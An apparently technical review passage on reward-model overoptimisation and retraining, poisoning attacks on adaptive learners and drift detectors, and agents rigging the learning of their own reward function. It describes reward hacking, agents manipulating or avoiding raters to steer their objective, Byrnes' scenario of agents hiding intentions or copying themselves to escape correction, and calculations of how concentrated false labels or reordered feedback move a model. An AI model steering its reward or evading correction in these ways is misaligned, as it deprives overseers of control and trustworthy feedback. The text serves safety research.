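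Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this damage grows. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then trained policies to maximise the smaller models' scores. The true score, as measured by the large model, first rose and then fell, even while the small model's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

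$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (it is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gains, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's mistakes eat into them. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. At about 2.7 times that distance, the true score is back where it started, and further training makes the policy worse than it was at the beginning.

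Larger steps on the old data would probably not have helped. Gao and colleagues found that training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the true score, while training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Reopening a reward model is therefore useful mainly if there is new feedback on what the policy is doing now.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the benefit of retraining. If engineers use $k$ reward models in turn, each for an equal share of the distance, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the true score is $\beta d \log k$ higher than with one model. The peak is then $k$ times as far out and $k$ times as high. They had not tested this prediction and warned that it must break down when $k$ gets too large. The formula also doesn't give the number of new comparisons each retraining needs. *Revisiting scaling laws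 for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect.

### Experiments with updated reward models

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, again with a large reward model as the rater. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, the rater compared its answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. After the first round, policies that had moved far from their starting point got negative true scores. By the fourth round, true scores stayed positive at similar distances when each round's policy started afresh. But the gains flattened after three rounds, and every method left a little over-optimisation.

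Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Using only the latest round worked less well. A mixed sample no larger than one round also worked less well, which suggests that much of the benefit came from having more data.

Pooling the data gives every comparison equal weight, as a sample average does. That suited this experiment because the simulated rater's preferences never changed. If they had changed just before the fourth round, three-quarters of the pooled labels would have been out of date.

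A better reward model did not always fix the policy. The most reliable approach was to restart the policy from its original state in every round. Policies that continued from the previous round and over-optimised again in the second round did not get back above an average true score of zero. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policies' outputs, which left too little room for further learning. Correcting the objective therefore helps more when it is done early.

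*Cooper* (2025) updates the reward model alongside the policy instead of in separate rounds. With a fixed reward model, the policy collapsed at around step 120. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 58% to below 52%, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1. With an updated reward model, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and the final accuracy was 58.05%. This is barely above the policy's accuracy before the collapse, so the updates mainly prevented the drop in accuracy.

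A reward model may have to be corrected quickly. *CoRe* (2026) studied a video generator with a reward model that scored the generator's internal representation of a video. Within a few hundred updates, the generator had moved into a region where the fixed reward model scored every video highly, regardless of quality. The paper's proposed method keeps refitting the reward model to the generator's current samples. In such a case, a nearly frozen reward model could easily adapt too late, because reopening can take thousands of updates.

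Retraining can also fail. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that policies still exploited a reward model after the researchers retrained it on the exploits they had discovered. Its accuracy on test comparisons went from 78.48% to 78.61%. The paper's method, Dynalize, penalises particular patterns and updates the penalties during training. This worked better than the reward model alone, but it can only penalise patterns that have already appeared in the policy's output.

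*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that updating the reward model along with the policy reduces the mismatch between them, but warns that the two can converge on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

### Changes in the world model and in people's judgements

A reward model can become wrong even if the policy stays the same. Some agents have a world model, which predicts the consequences of their actions and may keep learning throughout their lives. If the reward model takes the world model's internal representation as input, a change in that representation changes the reward.

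Suppose one unit in the world model outputs 1 when a room is clean, and the reward model multiplies it by 4. After more training, the unit outputs 0.5 for the same clean room. The reward falls from 4 to 2, although people's preferences and the reward model's weights haven't changed. If people keep rating clean rooms at 4, every error is +2, and the weight should rise to 8. Freezing the reward model would leave the reward wrong. To keep the objective fixed, a designer would also have to freeze the representation, perhaps by giving the reward model its own copy of the layers it reads.

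This example is an argument, not an experimental result. The nearest evidence is the video experiments in *CoRe*, but there the change was in the generator's outputs, and the reward model did not depend on a changing world model.

Raters also correct their own mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Once raters notice the trick, they will presumably start preferring real grasps, but a frozen reward model will keep rewarding the fake ones.

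### The case for freezing

When the reward model changes, so does the policy's objective. Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement learning algorithms that cope well with changing rewards. One of these algorithms limits how far the policy moves in each update and can explore too little when the reward changes, so they had to adjust its exploration bonus. Training with the learned reward tended to be less stable than training with the true one, although average performance was comparable. Some of that instability may have come from errors in the reward model rather than its changes.

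Their system also collected feedback less often over time, and the rate of new comparisons roughly halved each time the number of time steps doubled. This gave the reward model a good start while still letting it adapt to the agent's new behaviour. But like a step size of $1/n$, the schedule did not respond to errors, so labels would have kept arriving less often even if the reward model had suddenly become wrong.

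Another reason to freeze a reward model is that revising it can make the objective worse. If its inputs keep their meaning, a frozen model keeps its old mistakes but doesn't pick up new ones. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses a selective version of this protection. Its agent blocks learning updates that would lower future return according to its current estimate. This reduced reward hacking in small grid worlds and simulated robot-control tasks. However, the agent first needs examples without reward hacking to learn what its designers intended. If it learns the wrong thing, the same filter could block the updates that would correct the mistake.

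### Rewards that users adjust

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) favor reopening. They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, over months or years, and argue that a fixed system can become badly suited to a changing world. They propose that a neural network compute the reward from measurable signals and from the agent's interactions with its user. If the user asks to get fitter, for example, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's reports of satisfaction would then adjust how the network selects and combines those signals.

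In this arrangement, the agent maximises the current combination of signals, while a slower process changes the combination to improve user feedback. This resembles the method of Zheng, Oh and Singh described earlier, with user feedback instead of the game score as the outer objective. Silver and Sutton argue that it would let people correct a bad reward gradually. If an agent were told to make paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

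Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the plan would fail for sufficiently capable agents. He accepts that engineers can fix today's systems by watching what they do, switching them off and changing the reward. But an agent that plans well enough would plan around these corrections. It might hide its intentions or copy itself to another computer. A critic learns that such a plan was bad only after the agent has carried it out, and by then the update may be too late. No step-size rule can solve this problem, because it too can respond only after the error occurs.

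Byrnes's main objection to the two-level design is that it can only choose among the reward functions the network can produce. If the network combines 100 signals and every combination leads to dangerous behaviour, choosing among them more cleverly doesn't help. Reopening the step sizes lets the weights move, but it doesn't add a good objective to the set they can reach. He also objects that an agent could raise its reward by forcing people to give positive feedback.

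Neither side tested its argument in an experiment. The retraining results above give Silver and Sutton some support, since updated reward models reduced exploitation, but those policies were much weaker than the agents Byrnes has in mind. Gao and colleagues said their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and cautioned against extrapolating their results to models that are. Who is right depends on whether people can correct the reward before the agent can prevent it, and whether the reward network can represent something safe to maximise.

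### What an error means for a reward model

A critic and a reward model can have the same sequence of errors, but the errors mean different things. If a critic predicts a total reward of 10 and only 4 arrives on average, the prediction was too high. Bootstrapping can make a critic's predictions wrong for a while, but real rewards keep arriving and can eventually correct them.

A reward model has no such independent check. Its error only measures disagreement with the feedback, and the feedback may itself be wrong. Suppose a reward model gives a 90% probability that people prefer answer A to answer B, but new raters choose B 80% of the time. The average error is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, which is large and systematic. It could have several causes:

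| Cause | Example | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong | It learned to favour long answers, and the policy now writes rambling ones | Learn from the new labels and keep the old ones |
| The raters have changed | They have found out that the confident answers contained invented facts | Learn from the new labels and discount the old ones |
| The feedback is corrupted | Someone has submitted false labels, or the agent has influenced the raters | Keep the old scores |

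IDBD, Autostep and SwiftTD cannot distinguish these cases because they compute each step size only from past inputs, past errors and the designer's settings. If two situations produce the same inputs and errors, the algorithm must produce the same step sizes in both, even if the weights should move in only one of them. A better formula of the same kind would have the same limit. Telling the cases apart requires other information, such as who gave each label or what a trusted panel thinks of the same answers.

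The model should learn in both of the first two cases, but even these call for different treatment. The pooling that worked best for Wolf and colleagues suits a model that made a mistake while its raters stayed the same. If the raters have changed, pooling keeps their outdated labels and slows the correction.

A reward model can also be badly wrong when its prediction errors average zero. If raters believe that the robotic hand is really grasping the ball, a reward model that gives the trick a high score predicts their choices correctly, and its errors give an error-driven rule no basis for raising its step sizes. Gao and colleagues distinguish this gap between labels and human intent from the gap between the reward model and the labels. Their experiments covered only the second gap, because the labels came from the large reward model and were correct by definition. The experiments by Wolf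 and colleagues also covered only the second gap. They are good evidence that updating a reward model helps when the feedback is right, but they did not test wrong feedback.

Whether an error counts as systematic also depends on how the designers expect raters to behave. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, so their model never predicts a preference with more than 95% probability. On an obvious pair, if raters pick the worse clip 5% of the time, the model's errors average zero. Without this allowance, a model that gives the better clip a 99.9% probability would have an average error of about −0.05 on the same labels. An adaptive rule could then raise the step sizes in response to ordinary human mistakes.

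### An extrapolation from critics

None of the published systems described here has a reward model whose step sizes depend on its errors. Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model from the same base in every round, with a preset step size of 0.00001. Christiano and colleagues did respond to errors, by adjusting the strength of a penalty on large weights to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. This affects how closely the reward model fits its data, but it does not selectively reopen learning in particular weights.

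Applying IDBD or SwiftTD to a reward model is therefore an extrapolation from their use in critics and other predictors. The mathematics would not need to change much. For a linear reward model trained on comparisons, repeating the IDBD derivation gives the trace

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i\,\big(1-\alpha_i\,P(1-P)\,\Delta x_i^2\big)^+ + \alpha_i\,\delta\,\Delta x_i ,$$

where $\Delta x_i$ is the difference between the two answers' inputs and $\delta$ is the error in the predicted preference. The new factor $P(1-P)$ is at most 0.25 and is close to zero when the model is confident. Old movement would therefore fade from the trace more slowly than in ordinary IDBD, which could delay reopening if the weight now needs to move the other way.

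A more practical obstacle is the limited supply of feedback. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human comparisons for each Atari game, about five hours of work. By the earlier estimate for IDBD, a weight with a step size of $10^{-6}$ needs about 14,000 updates before its step size grows by a factor of 2.7, even with a steady error of 1, the largest possible for a comparison. The labels would run out before then unless training reused each comparison several times.

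## Can outsiders reopen a component with false errors?

Outsiders can reopen a component with false errors if they can supply the data it learns from. An error-driven rule raises a step size when successive errors point in the same direction, regardless of who produced them. People who submit ratings, examples or text can therefore create a run of such errors and teach a nearly frozen component something false.

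### The cost of a false correction

Suppose an estimate is correctly at 0 and an outsider starts sending false observations of 1. The table shows how many false observations it takes to move the estimate to 0.5. These numbers are calculated from the update rules, not measured in experiments.

| Rule | State when the false observations start | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sample average | 10,000 past observations | 10,000 |
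| IDBD | Step size 0.0001, meta-step size 0.01 | About 2,300 |
| Constant step size | 0.1 | 7 |
| Trigg-Leach | Smoothing 0.1, smoothed error 0, smoothed absolute error 0.5 | 3 |

The Trigg-Leach rule sets the step size to the absolute value of the smoothed error divided by the smoothed absolute error. Its step sizes here are 0.18, 0.30 and 0.37, which move the estimate to 0.18, 0.43 and then 0.64.

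Every number in the table would be the same if the target had really moved to 1. Cutting the smoothing constant to 0.01 raises the number of false errors needed to reopen learning under the Trigg-Leach rule from three to nine, but a genuine correction then takes nine observations too.

The Trigg-Leach rule also recovers faster. Once the false observations stop, it needs six true ones to remove half of the damage, while the sample average needs 20,000. It needs more than three because the smoothed error still has the wrong sign at first, and the step size drops to about 0.03 before rising again. Quick recovery may be enough for a critic, but it is less reassuring for a reward model, because the policy trains on the false objective in the meantime. Wolf and colleagues found that correcting the reward model does not always repair the policy.

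The timing of false data matters as well. Suppose an estimate is built from 10,000 true observations of 0 and 100 false observations of 1. A sample average ends at about 0.01 in any order. With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate averages about 0.01 if the false observations are evenly spread, but ends at nearly 1 if they all come last. Rules that respond to agreement between errors share this weakness, so an outsider with few false labels can do the most damage by concentrating them.

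### Valid and malicious change

Concept drift, a similar problem studied in research on data streams, is a change over time in the data or in the right answers. Many systems pair a classifier with a drift detector. When the detector gives a warning, the system starts saving recent examples. If the detector then confirms a change, the system replaces the classifier with one trained on those examples. This works like a step size that stays near 0 and occasionally jumps to 1.

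*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes valid drift, which the classifier should follow, from adversarial drift, which someone creates by inserting false data. False data can trigger an unnecessary update, slow the classifier's adaptation to a real change, or waste the time of the experts who label suspicious examples.

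They describe two kinds of poisoning. In instance-based poisoning, the false examples are isolated, such as single mislabeled examples. These usually don't set off the detector, but they interfere with learning after a real change. In concept-based poisoning, the false examples form a consistent pattern, as real data from a new situation would. An outlier filter then helps little, because each false example resembles the others.

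Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish real changes from malicious ones by assuming that a real change becomes more and more common in the data stream, while attacks come and go and make up a small share of it. This assumption seems reasonable for many attacks, but a patient attacker could violate it. A defence based on it might also reject a real change that affects only rare cases, because such a change would remain a small share of the data.

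The robust detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent examples and their labels from a compressed summary. If it reconstructs new examples badly, the data may have changed. The detector averages the reconstruction error over batches of 25 to 100 examples and tests whether the trend in one batch helps predict the trend in the next. If it doesn't, the detector signals a change. Two additions protect the network's training by reducing the influence of examples with unusually large losses and switching off inputs that appear corrupted.

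Korycki and Krawczyk compared it with five standard detectors on six artificial and six real data streams, each with at least a million examples. For instance-based poisoning, they gave 5% to 25% of the examples a random wrong label. For concept-based poisoning, they inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 examples each. All the detectors worked with the same type of classifier. The table averages the published robustness scores over the twelve streams.

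| Detector | Isolated false labels | False concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard detector, all examples labelled | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Robust detector, all examples labelled | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Best standard detector, 5% to 30% labelled | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Robust detector, 5% to 30% labelled | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The scores are more useful as a ranking than as percentages. Korycki and Krawczyk define the score as the share of performance lost, which would make lower scores better, but they treat higher scores as better throughout. They also published a two-page *Correction* (2024) to the article, which anyone relying on the exact figures should consult.

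In these tests, the consistency of the false examples mattered more than their number. On a stream of a million examples, the heaviest concept-based attack inserted 25,000 false examples, while the lightest instance-based attack inserted 50,000. Yet all six detectors scored lower against concept-based attacks than against instance-based ones on all twelve streams. With enough false concepts, the classifiers paired with standard detectors all did worse than random guessing.

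Against isolated false labels, limiting the influence of extreme examples raised the average score from 0.58 to 0.71, more than switching off suspicious inputs did. Switching off suspicious inputs worked better against false concepts, raising the score from 0.35 to 0.60, and combining the two protections raised it to 0.70.

The classifiers kept high accuracy on streams that also contained real changes, so the defence did not block all learning. But Korycki and Krawczyk did not measure how many extra examples the robust detector needs before it detects a real change. Some delay seems likely, because the first examples of a real change also differ from earlier examples.

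### Checking before reopening

An attacker can change the data a classifier sees without falsifying any labels. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) studies attackers who probe a deployed classifier and then alter their behaviour to get past it, as a spammer might reword messages to pass a filter. The new messages are still spam, so the classifier is now wrong and should learn from them. Freezing learning whenever an attack is suspected would help the spammer.

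A proposed defense trains two models on separate sets of input features. One model makes the predictions that outsiders see, while the other stays hidden. An attacker can learn by trial and error how to get past the visible model, but gets no feedback about the hidden one. If the two models start to disagree more often, the system collects a batch of examples and asks an expert to label them. It retrains only if those labels confirm that accuracy has fallen.

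Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on four datasets, including one of phishing websites and one of mouse movements by people and bots. Each stream had 20,000 examples, and a simulated attack started halfway through. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | Examples labelled |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 72.3% | 0% |
| Watching for uncertain predictions | 72.1% | 0% |
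| Visible and hidden models | 93.6% | 2.5% |
| Checking every prediction against its label | 95.7% | 100% |

Monitoring for uncertain predictions never detected the attack, because the simulated attackers avoided cases where the classifier was likely to be unsure. The version with a hidden model redivided the features between the two models after each attack. This gave better accuracy on average than keeping the original division, but could eventually reveal the hidden features to a persistent attacker.

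Accuracy is about two percentage points lower with the check than with full labelling. The check also delays retraining, because the system waits for 500 more examples after the first alarm. And it relies on an expert whose labels are correct. If the attacker could supply those labels too, the check would confirm the false change.

A similar check could protect a reward model from false ratings. In the earlier example, the model predicted that 90% of people would prefer answer A, but 80% of new ratings favoured B. Before raising any step sizes, the system could ask trusted raters for 20 judgements on such pairs. About 18 should favour A if the old score is right, but only about four if the new ratings are honest and representative. These extra judgements could be enough to tell the two cases apart, though they would take time to collect. An attacker could still waste the raters' time by triggering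 repeated checks.

Attackers can target the system that decides when to reopen learning. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against the drift detectors used alongside them. A defence that protects the classifier may therefore leave the detector exposed, so both need testing. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) shows the opposite failure, in which common detectors can miss some real changes entirely, though combining different detectors leaves fewer gaps.

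Korycki and Krawczyk, and Sethi and Kantardzic, tested systems that replace or retrain a classifier. These systems do not set step sizes based on whether errors agree. Their results are direct evidence about false data in continued training. Applying them to IDBD or SwiftTD is an inference, but those rules also respond to consistent errors, which supports it.

### Poisoned feedback

Reward models are exposed because they are trained on people's opinions. If a reward model keeps learning from its users, anyone with an account may be able to submit false preferences.

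When all the labels are pooled, it takes many false labels to reverse a clear preference. Suppose honest raters choose A over B 90% of the time, and a share $p$ of the labels comes from people who always choose B. Then $0.9(1-p)$ of the labels favour A, which falls below one half only when $p$ exceeds about 44%. Smaller shares still weaken the preference. At 10%, the difference between the two scores in the Bradley-Terry model falls from 2.20 to 1.45, so the policy gains less reward by producing the better answer.

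But 44% of the labels on one subject can be a tiny share of the total. For example, if 100 of 10,000 comparisons involve medical advice, 45 false labels could reverse a preference on that subject while making up only 0.45% of the data. In a deep reward model, related comparisons might offset part of this effect or spread it to other subjects.

Separate step sizes could make such a narrow attack harder to notice. When errors on one subject are consistent, IDBD can raise the step sizes of the weights for that subject and leave the rest nearly frozen. This lets it correct one mistake without disturbing other knowledge. But a false correction would hardly change the model's average accuracy, so engineers would need to monitor accuracy on each subject.

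The speed of the attack depends on the step-size rule. IDBD's slow reopening gives some protection, while SwiftTD's faster reopening would give less. Honest raters would also correct mistakes more slowly under IDBD than under SwiftTD.

One defence is to update only on the median of several people's ratings. With groups of five, two false ratings cannot push the median beyond the range of the three honest ones. If each group replaces a single observation in the Trigg-Leach example, an honest correction moves the estimate past halfway after three groups, or 15 ratings instead of three. The median also discards a sincere minority's ratings, and the defence fails if one person controls three of the five accounts.

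### Models that adapt during use

Some models learn from the same inputs that they process for users, so an outsider may not need access to a separate feedback system. In the DeltaNet layers described earlier, the text supplies both the address in memory and the value to store there. If a stored value is 0 and later text supplies a false 1 for the same address, a step size of 0.9 moves the stored value to 0.9 in one update. With the step size capped at 0.1, it would take seven repetitions to move the value past 0.5, but a user correcting a real mistake would need just as many. Training could in principle teach the layer to use smaller step sizes for unreliable text, if the text contains clues to its reliability.

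Other models adapt without any labels. An image classifier might subtract the average brightness of each batch to cope with changes in lighting. If honest inputs average 0 and an outsider supplies a tenth of the batch, each input with a value of 10, the average becomes 1 and every honest input shifts by −1. The classifier could then misjudge other people's unaltered images. Using a running average that gives the newest batch a weight of only 0.1 reduces the shift to 0.1. However, the running average would then take seven batches to absorb half of a real change in lighting, and an outsider who kept supplying a tenth of each batch could still cause half the original shift in that time.

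A false entry in a DeltaNet layer normally disappears when the sequence ends, but it can affect later sessions if engineers save the layer's memory. They could let the memory change freely during a session but check it against trusted examples before saving it. Honest corrections would still work immediately, but they would carry over to the next session only if the memory passes the check.

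## Can an agent steer the reopening of its own objective?

An agent's actions can affect the feedback its reward model learns from. A cleaning robot will get different ratings if it works while its owner watches than if it works at night. If training rewards the robot for high scores from the reward model, the robot may benefit from feedback that makes those scores easier to get.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. It warns that such an agent could manipulate the people who give feedback, because their answers determine what earns reward.

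### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier, so the child can earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" but only 1 if it is "doctor".

In general, let $h$ be the complete history of an agent's actions and observations, $\pi$ its policy and $R$ a reward function. The policy's value is

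$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h).$$

The history affects this value by determining both how well the agent scores under a given reward function, $R(h)$, and which reward function applies, $P(R \mid h)$. An agent can therefore raise the value by scoring better or by ending up with an easier reward function.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the expected reward function depends on the agent's policy. Suppose a child learns which career to pursue by asking a parent, and knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable.

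If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each career comes up half the time whichever parent the child asks. No policy changes these odds, so the process is unriggable. When the parents disagree, the result still depends on which one the child asks, but the child can't tell in advance which choice leads to which career. If it overheard one parent's opinion first, it could rig the outcome.

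An agent can't steer an uninfluenceable process, because the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree, because asking either one reveals the same fact.

An agent can exploit a process that is unriggable but influenceable, as a chess example shows. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward if its side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded when the *other* side wins. The chance that the reward favours white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still benefits from swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

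Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues proved a partial converse: for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of environments, that gives the same expected reward function after every history. In the family with four equally likely combinations, the construction assigns a reward function to each combination. If $R_B$ is the banker function and $R_D$ is the doctor function, it assigns $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ when both parents would say "banker", and $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ when they would disagree. After the mother says "banker", these two cases are equally likely, and their average is $R_B$.

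This equivalence does not make unriggable processes safe. Two processes with the same expected reward function also have the same best policy, so the chess agent would still lose on purpose.

Under a riggable process, an agent may even accept a guaranteed loss by every candidate reward function in order to change which one applies. Suppose asking the mother costs 1 point under either reward function, and the child again knows what both parents will say. Asking her gives 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father gives 1, so the child asks her. Yet asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 by the banker function, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor function. Armstrong and colleagues proved that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts such a loss, while every riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

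### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas on a four-by-three grid. Money lies one square above the agent and is worth 10 under the banker function. A stethoscope lies one square below and is worth 1 under the doctor function. The father stands one square to the left and the mother two squares to the right, and each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. An agent that asks neither parent maximises an equal mix of the two functions.

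The agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. The standard agent adopted the answer of the first parent it met. A comparison agent treated the mother's answer as correct whether or not it asked her. The table shows the value of each agent's best policy, with the mother's answer as the true standard.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent's behaviour | Value by its own standard | True value | Comparison agent's true value |
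|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent goes to the mother, even though her answer never varies, because only asking her changes its objective to the easy one. The second row matters more for a reward model that is supposed to accept corrections. Either parent would have corrected the agent's objective, and the agent learned to avoid both. A reward model that did the same would stay wrong even if its step sizes could rise, because it would never receive the corrective feedback.

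The agents updated each action value with a step size of $1/n$, where $n$ was the number of updates to that value. So a decaying step size in the component that judges actions does not prevent rigging and only helps the agent settle on the rigging policy.

In their conclusion, Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while the agent is running will "almost certainly be riggable". A reward model designed to reopen would be such a process. They leave open whether an "almost unriggable" compromise could be easier to modify.

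### The order of feedback

The following argument applies these definitions to step sizes, which Armstrong and colleagues' results do not cover. Suppose a reward model learns one score from four labels: 1, 1, 0 and 0. A sample average gives 0.5 in any order. With a constant step size of 0.5 and a starting score of 0, the score moves to 0.5, 0.75, 0.375 and finally 0.19. If the labels arrive in reverse order, it ends at 0.75, because the last label counts eight times as much as the first.

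An agent that can predict who will approve and choose when to ask each person could therefore influence the score without hiding or falsifying any label. It would ask the people it expects to disapprove before asking those it expects to approve.

An error-driven step size gives the agent a second way to steer its objective, because the order of the labels also changes the size of the steps. Under Plakhov and Cruz's multiplicative rule, the step size doubles when consecutive errors share a sign and halves otherwise. The table compares three orders of the same eight labels under this rule, with a starting score of 0.5, a starting step size of 0.1 and a maximum step size of 0.8.

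| Order of the labels | Sample average | Constant step size of 0.1 | Error-driven step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four 0s, then four 1s | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.995 |
| Four 1s, then four 0s | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.005 |
| Alternating, starting with 0 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Reordering the labels moves the final score by about 0.12 at most with the constant step size, but can move it across almost the whole range with the error-driven one. IDBD reacts much more slowly than this error-driven rule, so it would give an agent less control over the score with so few labels.

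The alternating order leaves the score near where it started and shrinks the step size to about 0.0008. An agent that already scores well could therefore collect evenly mixed feedback to keep its reward model nearly frozen and slow any later correction.

A sample average ignores order, but an agent can still rig it by choosing which labels to collect. If half the raters always give 1 and the other half always give 0, asking only the generous ones produces an average of 1. The agent doesn't even need to know anything about the raters. Suppose each label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent stops after one label if it is a 1 but otherwise collects one more. The expected average is then

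$$\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 \times 0 = 0.625,$$

although the true mean is 0.5.

A small change to the step sizes prevents this particular trick. Start the score at 0.5 and use step sizes of 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. If every approval rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the expected score after the same stopping rule is exactly 0.5. The score is then the best estimate given the labels so far, and the agent cannot predict which way the next label will move it. (It can still rig the score by choosing generous raters.)

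Armstrong and colleagues describe this property as a martingale, meaning that the expected reward function after the next observation equals the present one. For a single weight with an input of 1, one more label changes the weight on average by the step size times the error the agent can foresee. If the agent can decide whether to collect that label, the process is unriggable only when the step size or the foreseeable error is zero.

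Error-driven rules raise the step size when errors begin to point in the same direction, which is also when the next error is easiest to foresee. A reward model is therefore easiest to steer just as it reopens. A better rule wouldn't remove this problem. If the agent can foresee the direction in which a reward model is wrong, any step size that lets honest labels correct the model also lets the agent affect the outcome by withholding those labels.

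### Learners that changed their own data

The parents example assumes that the agent knows how its actions affect its objective. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether something similar can happen without that knowledge. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data that the learner itself causes. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the learner does not act on it. They asked whether adding an outer loop would lead the learner to act on it.

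The main outer loop was population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, then randomly changes settings such as the step size.

In the prediction test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so it should predict 0 for each. But if its prediction for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other number will be exactly 0 next time. A prediction just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the current expected squared error and removes the other number's variance from the next step's error. It therefore lowers the total expected error over the two steps whenever that variance is above 0.25. A learner fails the test if it lowers its error this way.

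In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent only on the current round's reward, so it was supposed to defect. Cooperation meant it had picked up an incentive to influence its own future.

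Gradient-based learners almost never failed either test without an outer loop, but they often failed when population-based training was added, especially when populations were large and copying was frequent. The loss and the reward stayed the same, so adding the outer loop was enough to change the behaviour.

One explanation is that the outer loop optimises over a longer horizon than the learner. Krueger and colleagues tested this in the dilemma with another outer loop, which optimised total reward over the last $T$ rounds. The agents cooperated only when $T$ was greater than 1. But population-based training could produce cooperation even when it evaluated agents on a single round, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation.

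The other explanation is that cooperation correlates with high rewards, because an agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round too. To test this, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning that counted only the current reward and had no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent still ended up cooperating most of the time. These agents estimated action values by sample averages, so hidden incentives can appear without a learned step size. However, the agent always learned to defect unless the researchers gave it a bad first memory of defecting and started it in the state that follows cooperation.

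#### The recommendation experiment

The recommendation experiment simulated 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Showing an article to one type of user increased that type's interest in similar articles. Users also became more likely to return if they liked what they saw. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 recommenders trained with and without population-based training, over 20 trials. The outer loop compared the recommenders' accuracy every 10 steps.

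With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated. Some of this would have happened anyway, because the simulation made every recommendation affect its users. Comparing recommenders at equal accuracy gives better evidence. Above 60% accuracy, those trained with the outer loop had changed their users more than those trained without it, but at low accuracy they had changed them less.

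#### What this implies for learned step sizes

These results are only indirect evidence about learned step sizes, because population-based training copies weights as well as settings. It can select and copy a learner whose weights already happen to exploit the trick. In the recommendation experiment, it only copied learners and didn't tune the step size.

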